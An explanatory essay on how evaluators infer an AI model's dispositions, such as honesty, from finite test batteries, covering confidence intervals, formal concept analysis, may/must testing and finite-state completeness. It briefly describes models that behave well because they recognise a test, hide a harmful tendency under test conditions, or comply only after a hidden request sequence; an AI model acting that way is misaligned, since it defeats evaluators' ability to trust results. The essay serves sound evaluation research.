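# Inferring an AI model's dispositions from a finite set of behavioural tests, and whether the result survives new tests

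## What evaluators claim when they say a model is disposed to do something

In a behavioural evaluation, evaluators put an AI model in prepared situations, score its responses, and use the scores to judge how it will behave elsewhere. Most current work concerns large language models, which are programs that produce text and can take actions such as running code when developers connect them to tools. Evaluators use the scores to support claims like "this model is good at mathematics" or "this model tends to deceive users". Both claims also cover situations that nobody has tested. Nobody can run every possible test, so a claim that fits the results so far may not fit the next one.

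Suppose an evaluator holds 50 conversations with a model. In each one, the model makes an error and the user then asks about it. The model admits the error in 48 of them, and the evaluator calls the model honest.

The word "honest" runs together three claims of very different strength:

- The observed rate was 48 out of 50, or 96%. If the scoring is right, this is simply a fact about those conversations.
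- The model would also admit most of its errors in conversations that nobody has held yet.
- The model admits errors because something in it favours truthful reporting.

The claim about the cause is the easiest to get wrong. A model that had merely learned to apologise to any user who sounds doubtful would get the same 48 out of 50. It would also apologise for errors it never made, but none of the 50 conversations includes a user who doubts a correct answer.

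Statistics helps with the claim about untested conversations, up to a point. Evaluators who report error bars usually compute them from the central limit theorem, which treats the average of many results as normally distributed. For 48 out of 50, this gives a 95% interval of about 91% to 101%, though a rate above 100% is impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, a formula made for yes-or-no results. The Wilson interval here is about 87% to 99%. The usual formula also has trouble with scores further from 100%. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions and true success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

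Even the better interval is valid only if the 50 conversations are independent draws from one pool. If the evaluator wrote ten scenarios and worded each five ways, the results within a scenario will probably be correlated, which would make the true uncertainty larger than the interval suggests. The interval also applies only to the pool that was sampled, so one computed from short chats about factual slips doesn't show how the same model would behave when writing software for a client who will be angry about a bug.

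### Dispositions, capabilities and propensities

Philosophers have a word for properties like honesty, fragility and solubility: they are dispositions, properties that concern what a thing would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. A wine glass in a cupboard is fragile although nothing is happening to it. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that the properties evaluators care about in AI models are of this type, and they write a disposition as a conditional probability:

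p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour of interest, π is the features of the context that influence it, and θ is the properties of the system itself. For the glass, v is breaking, π is mainly the force of the impact, and θ is whatever properties of the material make it break. To measure fragility, an engineer keeps the kind of glass fixed, varies the force, and records how often glasses break at each level of force. The engineer needs evidence that force and material together cause the breaking, but doesn't need a theory of why glass cracks. Voudouris and colleagues hold that evaluators can likewise measure a model's dispositions without first understanding its internal workings.

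The formula covers two kinds of disposition, which depend on different features of the context. A capability is a disposition to succeed at a kind of task, and it varies with the demands of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum or steps in a proof. A propensity is a disposition to choose a kind of behaviour, and it varies with incentives and cues, such as a moral justification for a harmful request, a user who seems vulnerable, or signs of monitoring. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do.

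Capabilities and propensities also tend to produce curves of different shapes. Success at arithmetic falls as the sums get harder. A propensity may have a best range in the middle, since a model can be too cautious as well as too reckless. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado et al., 2026) therefore extends the usual statistical curve for capabilities to one with a lower and an upper limit, so that a model does well on an item when its propensity lies between them.

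Voudouris and colleagues call capabilities and propensities conceptually independent, which seems right as a matter of definition, but a single test result can depend on both. A model has to recognise an error before it can admit it. In the two conversations where the example model admitted nothing, it may have been evasive, or it may have failed to see that it was wrong. It would score 48 out of 50 in either case.

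A thing's dispositions may not match how it would behave when tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects counterexamples to the simple analysis that a thing is fragile if and only if it would break when struck. A glass wrapped in packing material would not break when struck, yet most people would still call it fragile; the packing masks the disposition. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break if struck near a man who hates styrofoam, because he would recognise its distinctive sound and tear it apart. Some philosophers reject these verdicts and say that the packed glass is only disposed to break when struck *without* its packing. If the ordinary verdicts are correct, evaluators who infer a disposition from behaviour can be wrong in both directions. A model may have a harmful tendency that the test conditions suppress, or it may behave well for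 a reason that has little to do with the trait the evaluator named, such as recognising that it is being tested (evaluators call this evaluation awareness).

Under one proposed repair, a thing has a disposition if it would show the behaviour in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. This is close to how the evaluator treats a result of 48 out of 50. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is very hard to say how much weight each possible case should carry. A conversation about a wrong drug dose may deserve more weight than one about a misspelt name. An evaluator who averages over 50 conversations weights them all equally, probably without having considered the choice.

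### Why an average is not yet a measurement

According to Voudouris and colleagues, measuring a disposition takes three steps. The evaluator states which features of the context are supposed to influence the behaviour, measures those features independently of how the model performs, and then varies them to map how the probability of the behaviour changes. For arithmetic, the features might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. The result is a curve or surface, or a number derived from it, such as the largest number of steps at which the model still nearly always succeeds. Voudouris and colleagues also sketch a parallel procedure for honesty under pressure.

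The requirement of independence prevents circular reasoning. If an evaluator calls a question "hard" because models fail it, then "models fail hard questions" is true by definition. Much current use of item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates question difficulty and AI models' ability from the same table of scores, has been criticised for this circularity.

Averaging scores over a fixed set of questions skips all three steps. Voudouris and colleagues compare a model's score of 62.5% on MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems, to an attempt to measure the temperature of a cup of tea without a thermometer. Someone dips eight things into the tea, including tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and a hand, and counts how many react. Five do, so the person reports a temperature of 62.5%. This number rises with heat, but it also depends on which eight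 objects were within reach, and it gives no basis for a statement about hotter or colder tea.

Two models can each admit their errors in 48 of 50 test conversations but fail in different patterns. One fails in two conversations that have nothing particular in common. The other fails in the only two where admitting the error meant losing the task, and admits its errors in the 48 where honesty carried no penalty. A buyer of the second model would want to know how it behaves under pressure, but its average score is identical to the first model's.

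The argument has a limit, which Voudouris and colleagues partly concede. If the questions are a fair sample of some larger pool, the average does converge on the success rate in that pool. Someone who plans to use the model on that mix of tasks has a usable prediction and may not care about the curve. The average stops being a reliable prediction when the mix changes, and for claims about safety the mix nearly always changes. Evaluators also can't count on the sample being fair. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (standard test sets). According to Voudouris and colleagues' summary, over a quarter relied on convenience samples of questions, and nearly half targeted something whose definition was contested or missing.

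The three steps are hard to carry out. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled theory of which cues bring out deception in a language model. The cues are also hard to measure. Romero and colleagues had one language model write 8,376 test items for 28 propensities, each aimed at a chosen range on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. A second language model then rated every item without seeing the intended range. Its rating matched that range exactly for 30.5% of the items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. The two models therefore agree to some extent about where items fall on the scale, but one level is a large step on a seven-level scale, and the ratings were not checked against an outside standard. Some studies vary the context anyway. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), for example, changed 12 features of the environment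 across 23 language models to see which of them affected unsanctioned behaviour.

### What counts as the model

The evaluator first has to decide which thing has the disposition. A language model is at its core a mathematical function fixed by its architecture and its weights, the numbers set in training. Users almost never interact with that function alone, because developers add a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's first message), sampling settings that control how random the word choices are, filters on inputs and outputs, and tools such as search.

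Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify the model with the core function and treat everything else as background conditions of the test. Voudouris and colleagues think no single choice of what to count as the model is right for all purposes. A fragile glass in a protective box is still fragile, but the glass and the box together are a different object, and an evaluator can legitimately study either.

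The choice affects how an evaluator interprets new results. Suppose the system prompt told the model to be candid about its errors in the 50 conversations, and the next 50 take place without that prompt. If the rate drops, Harding and Sharadin would describe one model under two sets of conditions, while an evaluator who had certified the whole product would say that the second batch tested a different product. Either description works if the evaluator recorded the prompt, the tools and the settings. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the drop counts against the original claim.

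### Adding tests to a battery

A *test* is a situation given to the model, with a rule for scoring its response. A *battery* is the finite set of tests that a conclusion is based on, here the 50 conversations. A *characterisation* is the evaluator's description of the model based on the battery, which may be a score, a trait level, a ranking, a verdict such as "honest", or a set of models that remain possible. A characterisation is *stable under added tests* if it stays the same, or changes only within its stated uncertainty, when the evaluator adds tests to the battery.

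Tests can be added in at least four ways, and they put different parts of the claim at risk.

Running more tests of the same kind mostly narrows the uncertainty. With 480 admissions in 500 conversations, the Wilson interval shrinks to about 94% to 97%. Some error can remain, because many evaluators use another language model as the judge, and that judge may favour one system's way of phrasing an admission. Only adding judges reduces this part of the error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) isolates it and shows that adding questions leaves it unchanged.

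A reworded test keeps the situation and changes the phrasing or the answer format. If the model admits an error when the user writes "Are you sure?" but denies it when the user writes "Please double-check", then the score depended partly on the wording.

A new setting changes the situation itself, for instance from a chat to a long programming job. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a man who can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries. Testing him on Yuan dynasty vases gives evidence about his skill with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Likewise, a model's behaviour in chats is evidence about its behaviour in programming jobs only to the extent that those settings are alike. A finding has external validity if it carries over to other settings.

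The last kind of test checks a consequence that evaluators have not yet examined. If the model admits errors because it favours truthful reporting, it should also volunteer an error that the user has missed and decline to confess to one that it never made. If it admits errors out of a habit of apologising, it should confess even to the error it never made. One well-chosen test of this kind can distinguish the two explanations better than another 500 conversations like the first 50.

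### What can change when the battery grows

Only some changes in a result count against the original claim. More data should narrow the interval around a score, so a narrower interval around the same score is not a sign of instability. Not every change in the score is a sign of instability either. Suppose a second batch of 50 similar conversations yields 43 admissions, or 86%. That is just below the original interval of 87% to 99%, but the second batch has its own sampling error, and the combined rate of 91% lies inside the interval, so the characterisation has held. If the second batch yields 30 admissions, the combined rate is 78%, well outside the interval, and the characterisation was unstable.

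Pooling can also hide a failure. If an evaluator adds ten conversations from a new setting to the 500 above, and the model admits its error in only five of the ten, the combined rate is still about 95%. An evaluator who looks only at the total will report a stable score, although the model behaved quite differently in the new setting. Evaluators therefore need to examine the new results separately as well as in the total. Whether those results count against the original claim depends on how broad it was. They don't undermine the claim that the model admits errors in short factual chats, but they are evidence against the claim that it is honest.

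Rankings are less stable than scores. A second model that admits 46 errors out of 50 ranks below the first, but its interval, about 81% to 97%, overlaps heavily with the first model's. A few more conversations could reverse the order while both scores stay within their intervals.

Adding tests can also change how many traits the evaluator needs. If models that readily admit errors when asked are no better than others at volunteering them, a single trait called honesty does not explain both results, and the evaluator needs two traits.

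The verdict also depends on a threshold, as well as on all of this. If a model counts as "honest" at 90% or above, a drop from 91% to 89% reverses the verdict, although the model's measured behaviour has hardly changed. Even the fall from 96% to 78% would not change the verdict if the threshold were 50%.

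## Theory: describing a system by the tests it passes

An evaluator can characterise a model by listing the kinds of system it might still be. This is the easiest characterisation to treat mathematically, because it needs only a set of candidate systems, a set of tests, and a relation "passes" between them. For now, suppose that each candidate always responds to the same test in the same way, so it either passes or fails.

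The honesty example supplies a small case. The evaluator has five tests:

- t1: the model admits an error when the user asks "Are you sure?"
- t2: the model admits an error when the user writes "Please double-check."
- t3: the model stands by a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?"
- t4: the model volunteers an error that the user has missed.
- t5: the model admits an error when the user writes "That looks wrong."

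The evaluator can think of five kinds of system that the model might be:

| System | How it behaves | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 | t5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Reports its errors truthfully in every case | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| P2 | Admits real errors when asked, but never volunteers them | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| P3 | Apologises to any user who sounds doubtful | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
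| P4 | Volunteers its errors, but also confesses to errors it never made | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| P5 | Apologises only when it reads the words "Are you sure?" | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |

### Survivors and redundant tests

If the model passes t1 and t2, the evaluator can rule out P5, leaving P1 to P4. All four pass t5, so the evaluator already knows its result and t5 is redundant. A pass on t3 would be informative because it would rule out P3 and P4, and only P1 and P2 would remain.

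For any battery of tests T, let T′ be the set of candidates that pass every test in T. For any set of candidates S, let S′ be the set of tests that every candidate in S passes. The *closure* of the battery, T″, is then the set of tests that every candidate in T′ passes. In the table, {t1, t2}′ = {P1, P2, P3, P4} and {P1, P2, P3, P4}′ = {t1, t2, t5}, so the closure of {t1, t2} is {t1, t2, t5}.

This notation comes from formal concept analysis, the mathematical study of tables of objects and their attributes. *On interestingness measures of formal concepts* (Kuznetsov and Makhalova, 2016) lists three properties of the closure: it contains the original battery, closing it again adds nothing, and adding tests to a battery never shrinks its closure. A *formal concept* is a set of survivors paired with its closed set of tests, such as P1 to P4 with t1, t2 and t5.

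Adding a test can only rule out systems, because any system that passes every test in the larger battery also passes every test in the smaller one. The new test rules out no systems exactly when all the systems that pass the original tests also pass the new one, meaning it already belongs to the closure of the original battery.

The evaluator could have reached the same four survivors with t2 or t5 alone. Ibrahim, Missaoui and Vaillancourt (2021), in *Detecting Important Patterns Using Conceptual Relevance Interestingness Measure*, use the established term *minimal generator* for a set that gives the same result as the full set when no smaller part of it does. They count an attribute as relevant if removing it changes the set of objects picked out. By that standard, t1, t2 and t5 are all irrelevant, because dropping any one of them leaves the same survivors. But dropping both t2 and t5 would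 bring back P5, so an evaluator who trims a battery has to recheck the remaining tests after each removal.

Redundancy also depends on the list of candidates. If the evaluator had never thought of P3 and P4, t1 and t2 would leave only P1 and P2. Both pass t3, so the evaluator would think t3 redundant and skip it, even though it exposes a model with a habit of apologising. The list in the table is complete by assumption, but nobody has a complete list of the kinds of system a language model might be. For some simpler machines, theorists can limit the candidates tightly enough to prove that a finite battery is complete, as the next section explains.

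### The stability index

Formal concept analysis has a number for how much a result depends on the particular rows or columns in the table. Kuznetsov and Makhalova define *intentional stability* by deleting objects and checking whether the set of shared attributes stays the same, and they note that *extensional stability* has the mirror-image definition. With systems as objects and tests as attributes, the extensional version for survivors A and closed battery B is:

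σ(A, B) = (number of subsets D of B for which D′ = A) ÷ 2^|B|

|B| is the number of tests in B, so B has 2^|B| subsets. For the four survivors, B is {t1, t2, t5}, which has 8 subsets. The empty set leaves all five systems because it contains no test to fail, and {t1} also leaves all five. The other six subsets each contain t2 or t5, so each picks out P1 to P4. The index is therefore 6/8, or 0.75.

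In other words, if the evaluator tossed a coin for each of the three tests and kept only those that came up heads, the same four systems would survive with probability 0.75. The coin toss is a convention, and Kuznetsov and Makhalova also describe *robustness*, which allows other probabilities of keeping each row. They prove that stability is the special case where this probability is one half. If each test here had a 90% chance of being kept, the same four systems would survive with probability 0.99, because the evaluator would lose the result only by dropping both t2 and t5.

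The index measures how much a result depends on the tests already in the battery, not whether it will survive new ones. The four survivors have an index of 0.75, yet adding either t3 or t4 cuts them to two. The other results in the table also show this. After the evaluator adds t3, the survivors P1 and P2 have an index of 0.5, because only the subsets that contain t3 pick them out. If the model passes every test and only P1 remains, the index falls to 0.25. Using t1 by itself gives the highest possible index, 1, even though it rules nothing out.

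Rewording a test can also raise the index without making the conclusion safer. With t1 and n tests that separate the systems exactly as t2 does, the index is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. The index is 0.75 with two such tests and 0.999 with ten, although the same four systems survive in both cases.

*Scalable Estimates of Concept Stability*, by Buzmakov, Kuznetsov and Napoli, gives some experimental evidence that high stability in one sample from a population suggests high stability in others. Its samples were of objects, which correspond to systems here, but the mathematics is the same if rows and columns are swapped. The equivalent for batteries would be a prediction about further tests from the same pool, which need not include any test like t3.

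Intentional stability addresses the worry about missing candidates, but only for candidates the evaluator has already thought of. In 10 of the 16 subsets of P1 to P4, the tests that all members pass are exactly t1, t2 and t5, so the stability is 0.625. These 10 include every subset containing P3, because P3 passes only those three tests. The conclusion that t3 and t4 are still worth running therefore depends heavily on the evaluator having thought of P3, the habitual apologiser.

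Both versions are hard to compute for large tables. Kuznetsov and Makhalova note that computing the index is #P-complete, a class of counting problems with no known fast general method. A closed battery of 50 tests has about 10¹⁵ subsets, so researchers estimate the index from random subsets or calculate bounds on it.

### Systems that vary from run to run

A system may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, so there may be no single answer to whether it passes. *Testing Equivalences for Processes* (De Nicola and Hennessy, 1984) deals with this problem for processes, which are programs that run alongside other programs and interact with them. In its theory, the tester is also a process, which interacts with the system and gives a special signal if the test succeeds. A run counts as a failure if it gets stuck or goes on forever without that signal.

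A system *may pass* a test if at least one possible run succeeds. It *must pass* the test if every possible run succeeds. A test therefore has three possible results: the system always succeeds, sometimes succeeds, or never succeeds. Both properties are needed to identify the result, because "may pass" doesn't separate "always" from "sometimes" and "must pass" doesn't separate "sometimes" from "never". De Nicola and Hennessy call two systems equivalent if every test gives the same result for both.

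Two drinks machines each serve tea or coffee after a customer inserts a coin. The free-choice machine lets the customer press either button. The preset machine, as it takes the coin, selects out of sight which one of the two buttons will work. Both machines can serve tea, and both can serve coffee. They agree on every "may" test, and De Nicola and Hennessy's theory treats all pairs built this way as equivalent under "may" testing. But a customer who inserts a coin and presses tea always gets tea from the free-choice machine. The preset machine can fail this test because it may have selected coffee.

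Systems can also agree on "must" and differ on "may". Suppose one machine always freezes before it takes a coin, while another sometimes freezes and otherwise serves tea. Neither is guaranteed to pass any test that needs a response, so they agree on every "must". Only the second can pass the tea test, so they differ on "may". De Nicola and Hennessy say "must" reflects the view that a possible freeze is catastrophic, and "may" the view that it is unimportant.

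These relations also let us compare an old version of a system with a new one. If the new version must pass every test that the old version must pass, it is at least as dependable, even if the two are not equivalent.

Claims about what a system can do need different kinds of test from claims about what it cannot do, such as the claim that a model never deceives users. *Process Behaviour* (Cerone and Hennessy, 2010) works out which properties, written in a formal logic, a test can capture. A "may" test can capture "the system can do *a*", but no "must" test can. The reverse is true for "the system cannot do *a*", with a proviso about systems that never settle. Giving a system an extra ability never makes it fail a "may" test it would otherwise pass, so no "may" test can pick out the systems that lack the ability.

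Cerone and Hennessy also show that no single "may" test picks out exactly the systems that can do both a and b. If a system with both abilities may pass a test, then a system with just one of them may pass it too. A battery of two tests, one for a and one for b, does pick out exactly the systems that can do both.

Requiring a system to pass every test in a battery can't capture some combinations of properties. Suppose an evaluator would accept an assistant that cannot read private files or one that cannot send messages, since either limit prevents a leak. Cerone and Hennessy show that no single "must" test captures an "either cannot do a or cannot do b" property. Their argument applies to each test separately, so requiring the system to pass several such tests doesn't capture it either. The evaluator can still check the property by recording the two results separately and seeing whether at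 least one was a pass. A record of only "passed everything" or "failed something" would not be enough.

### What repeated runs of a language model can show

A language model's output usually varies from run to run by design. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software uses these probabilities to draw one at random. The evaluator sees only some of the possible runs, but a model "must pass" a test only if every possible run passes.

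One successful run proves that the model may pass the test, and one failed run proves that it may fail. No finite number of runs proves that it must pass or that it must fail, because the next run could go the other way. In the earlier honesty example, where the evaluator held each conversation once, the results prove "may admit" for 48 conversations and "may not admit" for the other two, but they don't prove "must admit" for any. If developers remove all randomness, so that the same input always produces the same output, a single run proves that the model must pass or that it must fail, but only for that exact input.

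With plain sampling, "must pass" is probably the wrong standard. Every token has some chance of being drawn, so a model may produce almost any text, which means it *may* pass nearly every test and *must* pass almost none. The standard therefore can't distinguish a model that fails once in a million runs from one that succeeds once in a million. Some sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, which can make certain failures impossible, but an evaluator can't establish that by watching runs.

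The useful quantity is the failure rate, and a series of passes only puts an upper limit on it. A model that fails a test in 1% of runs will pass 50 independent runs in a row about 60% of the time. After 50 runs without a failure, a standard 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 6%, and after 500 it is about 0.6%. A product with a failure rate of 0.5%, which is within that second limit, would fail about 5,000 times in a million uses.

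Randomness also makes candidates harder to rule out. In the table, a pass on t2 rules out P5. If P5 instead passed t2 on one run in ten, a single pass would not rule it out. Three passes in a row would have a probability of one in a thousand under P5, which would give the evaluator good reason to doubt P5 but not rule it out. A single failed run can still rule out every candidate that always passes the test. Otherwise, the evaluator has to compare how probable the results are under each candidate.

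### Richer tests separate more systems

Whether two systems count as equivalent also depends on what the tester can do. Consider two programs that play a guessing game. The user asks the program to think of either a cat or a dog, and later asks which one it was. One program, the early chooser, picks the animal at the first request and keeps the choice in hidden notes. The other, the late chooser, picks only when the user asks for the answer.

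A tester who plays each game once from beginning to end can't tell the two programs apart, because both sometimes answer "cat" and sometimes "dog" after the same exchanges. De Nicola and Hennessy's theory treats systems of this form as equivalent under both "may" and "must" testing, and they remark that their equivalence tends to ignore when a system makes its choices.

A tester who can copy a game halfway through can tell them apart. After the program says that it has thought of an animal, the tester makes two copies of its complete state, including the hidden notes, and asks each copy for the answer. Copies of the early chooser always agree, while copies of the late chooser sometimes don't. One disagreement proves that the program had not yet chosen. Agreement is weaker evidence, because if the late chooser picks each of two animals half the time, ten pairs of copies would all agree by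 luck about once in a thousand attempts.

Evaluators can often run this kind of test on a language model, because they can save a conversation and continue it twice. But they need to copy the hidden notes as well as the visible text. Otherwise, the early chooser has to pick again in each copy and will look just like the late one. Two evaluators with different access to the same model can therefore run different classes of tests, and one may be able to distinguish systems that the other cannot.

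Many levels lie between the weakest and the strongest testers. Van Glabbeek (2001), in *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum I*, compared definitions of equivalence for a restricted class of processes and found fifteen distinct ones. He motivated them with imagined experiments in which a tester pushes buttons on a machine. For example, a tester can't tell the two drinks machines apart by recording only the order of events, but can by also noticing when a button doesn't move. All fifteen definitions agree for deterministic processes, in which each action leads to only one possible next state. The choice of test class therefore matters most for systems that vary from run to run, as language models usually do.

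Even for a fixed class of tests, there may be no general method for proving that two systems are equivalent. De Nicola and Hennessy describe processes in a language that can imitate any computer program, and they point out that, as a result, no fixed list of axioms applied by mechanical rules can prove every true equivalence in it. They do give a complete set of axioms for processes without loops.

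Building a system into a larger one can also reveal a difference that direct tests missed. De Nicola and Hennessy give an example that can be restated with drinks machines. One component offers coffee straight away, and another takes a hidden internal step before it offers coffee. No test in their theory can distinguish the two components when each is tested alone. An engineer then builds each into a machine that can also serve tea. With the first component, a customer who presses tea always gets tea. With the second, the machine may take the internal step before the customer presses anything, and after that it can serve only coffee. An evaluator who finds two components equivalent would therefore still have to test the products that contain them.

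## Theory: when a finite battery is enough

A battery is *complete* for a class of systems if any system in the class that passes it would also behave correctly on every other possible test. Once a system passes a complete battery, further tests can't change the verdict, as long as the system belongs to the class. Every proof of completeness therefore rests on an assumption about the system that the battery can't confirm.

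### Machines with a limited number of states

A finite-state machine has a fixed set of internal states. Its current state and the next input together determine its output and the state it moves to. Vaandrager and Melse (2025), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use a turnstile as an example. A version that locks again behind each customer works like this:

| State | Insert a coin | Push the bar |
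|---|---|---|
| Locked | No response; becomes unlocked | Blocked; stays locked |
| Unlocked | No response; stays unlocked | Opens; becomes locked |

A tester has this specification and a real turnstile whose mechanism is hidden. Each test is a sequence of inputs that begins from the turnstile's starting state, and the turnstile passes if all its responses match the specification. Without further assumptions, no finite battery can prove that the turnstile will always match. If the longest test has 100 inputs, a faulty turnstile could match for 100 inputs and go wrong on the next one.

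Testers therefore assume that the real machine belongs to a particular set of machines, called the *fault domain*. It plays the same role as the list of five candidate systems in the honesty example. The most widely studied fault domain contains every machine with at most m states, and theorists call a battery *m-complete* if it is complete for that domain.

The W-method builds such batteries. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, credit it to Chow and Vasilevskii, who discovered it independently in the 1970s. If the real turnstile has no more states than the specification, the method has three steps:

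1. Reach every state. The turnstile starts locked, and one coin unlocks it.
2. Take every transition from each of those states, by inserting a coin or pushing the bar.
3. Identify the state that the transition led to. One push is enough, because only an unlocked turnstile opens.

The tester joins these steps into sequences and drops any sequence that is only the beginning of a longer one. Three tests remain: push–push, coin–coin–push and coin–push–push. A two-state turnstile that passes them will match the specification on every possible sequence. It blocks a push at the start and allows one after a coin, so it must be in different states at those two moments, and it has no other states. The pushes then show which of the two states each transition leads to, which fixes all four transitions.

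The guarantee no longer holds if the turnstile could have a third state. For example, a turnstile that lets one customer through and then stays locked, however many coins it receives, would pass all three tests because none of them includes a second paying customer.

To allow for k extra states, the W-method tries every sequence of up to k + 1 inputs between reaching a known state and identifying the next one:

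T = P · I^(≤k+1) · W

P contains the sequences that reach the specification's states, I^(≤k+1) contains all sequences of at most k + 1 inputs, and W contains the sequences that distinguish states. The dots mean that the tester joins one sequence from each set.

*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) proves that this battery is complete. If the real machine passes the tests in P · W, the sequences in P reach at least as many different states as the specification has, which leaves at most k states that P does not reach. Each of these is at most k inputs away from a state that P does reach, because the shortest route from the nearest such state passes only through other unreached states. The remaining tests try every transition from every state and check where it leads.

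For the turnstile, allowing one extra state raises the number of tests from three to six. One of the six is coin–push–coin–push, which exposes the turnstile that works only once. Each further state doubles the number, so ten extra states require 3,072 tests.

### The cost of allowing more states

The growth is easiest to see when the specification has a single state. Suppose an assistant should refuse every request, only two requests are possible, and the real assistant has at most m states. The evaluator can reach any of those states within m − 1 requests, because the shortest route never visits a state twice, and can test any transition from that state with one more request. Running all 2ᵐ sequences of m requests is therefore enough. That is 1,024 sequences for m = 10 and about 1.07 billion for m = 30. At one sequence per second, the larger battery would take 34 years.

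The evaluator can't leave out any of these 1,024 sequences, because each is the only test that exposes a particular ten-state machine. The machine works like a combination lock. Each correct request moves it one step forward, a wrong request sends it back to the start, and it complies only when all ten correct requests arrive in order. A lock with eleven states needs eleven correct requests, so it refuses throughout all 1,024 tests but would comply at the end of the right eleven-request sequence.

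Thirty states is also a very low limit. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. A program that remembers five yes-or-no facts can therefore have 32 states.

### Different assumptions about faults

Vaandrager and Melse limit how far away a machine's states can be, rather than how many it can have. Their fault domain contains the machines in which a tester can reach every state by a sequence from a chosen set, followed by at most k more inputs. The chosen set usually consists of the sequences that reach the specification's states. The two prove that the W-method's battery is also complete for this much larger class, so the same tests give a stronger guarantee.

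For the assistant that should always refuse, the 1,024 sequences cover every machine whose states are all within nine requests of the start. Such a machine can have up to 1,023 states, whereas the older guarantee covered at most ten. Vaandrager and Melse give the example of a 55-state, 13-input model of the FreeBSD TCP server, software that manages internet connections. With k = 2, the older guarantee covers machines with up to 57 states, while the new class includes some with 9,309. The eleven-state lock is still outside the class for the assistant, because its last state is ten requests from the start.

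Two batteries with the same m-state guarantee can differ in which faults they detect in machines with more than m states. Vaandrager and Melse examine five turnstile tests from another method, SPYH, which are complete for machines with up to three states. A faulty turnstile with five states passes all five tests but goes wrong on coin–push–coin–push, a sequence included in the W-method's six tests for the same limit. A tester who had run SPYH's five tests and was sure of the three-state limit would skip that sequence as redundant and miss the fault.

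Kruger and colleagues make batteries smaller by assuming that some inputs never lead to new states. In their example, two of a coffee machine's four inputs, tea and espresso, appear to do nothing. With k = 2, leaving those two out of the middle part of each sequence cuts the battery from 112 tests to 12. The assumption could be false, and Kruger and colleagues acknowledge that a tester can't check it from outside. They therefore combine batteries based on different assumptions and favour those that have already found faults.

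The proofs so far also require the tester to compare outputs exactly. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (Hierons and Mousavi, 2025) studies testers who accept any output close enough to the specified one. Suppose a thermostat should read 19 degrees in one state and 20 in another, and the tester allows an error of 0.5. A reading of 19.5 is acceptable in both states, so the tester can't tell from it which state the thermostat is in. Hierons and Mousavi show that the W-method can miss faults when the tester allows such errors, and they restore completeness by requiring a stronger separation between states. They note a similar problem with random systems, where the tester repeats each test and uses a statistical threshold to decide whether the results fit. Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to non-deterministic machines, in which the same input can lead to different states.

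Vaandrager and Melse say it is still an open question how often real faults fall inside their new class. They cite experiments by Hübner and colleagues, who planted bugs in an airbag controller and a speed monitor. In those experiments, the W-method's batteries did significantly better than random testing, even on behaviour outside the assumed class.

Other search methods can find faults that these batteries miss. Smetsers, Moerman and colleagues (2016), in *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing*, compared random samples from a W-type battery with a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly alters inputs to reach new parts of the code. On competition problems about which error states a program can reach, the fuzzer found more error states, but the W-type tests found some that the fuzzer missed.

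A small limit on the number of states is very hard to defend for a language model. Its response can depend on the whole conversation, so each conversation may put it in a different state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. The number of states is still finite if the model can read only a limited amount of text at once, but no battery could cover all of them.

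A limit on distance doesn't help much either. Even if every fault appeared within three tokens, the evaluator would have to try 125 trillion sequences, and a realistic trigger could be a whole sentence.

The W-method also needs a specification that gives the correct response to every input, and nobody has one for honesty. Evaluators could meet these conditions for some of the ordinary software around a model, such as a permission system that allows access to files only after the user approves. The system's engineers can write a full specification and may be able to find an upper limit on the number of states by inspecting the code.

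### Predicting every result from a few core tests

Another branch of theory deals with systems that behave randomly. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) defines a test as a sequence of actions and observations. Its result is the probability of seeing those observations if the tester takes those actions. In some systems, the results of a few *core tests* are enough to calculate the result of every other test.

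Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, explain when this is possible. They imagine an infinite table, the *system-dynamics matrix*, with a row for each history of past actions and observations and a column for each test. Each entry, p(t | h), is the probability that test t succeeds after history h. The *rank* of the matrix is the largest number of columns that a tester can choose so that none is a weighted sum of the others. If the rank is k, then k such columns can serve as the core tests Q, and every other test t has a fixed list of weights mₜ such that, for every history h:

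p(t | h) = p(Q | h) · mₜ

The dot means multiplying each core result by its weight and adding the products. No smaller set of core tests would work for this kind of formula. Littman and colleagues had already shown that a system with n hidden states needs at most n core tests, none longer than n steps.

A bag of coins gives a small example. Each coin lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the two types look the same. The tester draws one coin and tosses it repeatedly. If w is the probability, given the tosses so far, that the coin is the 0.9 type, then the chances of heads on the next toss and on the next two tosses are:

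P(H) = 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w

P(HH) = 0.81w + 0.01(1 − w) = 0.01 + 0.8w

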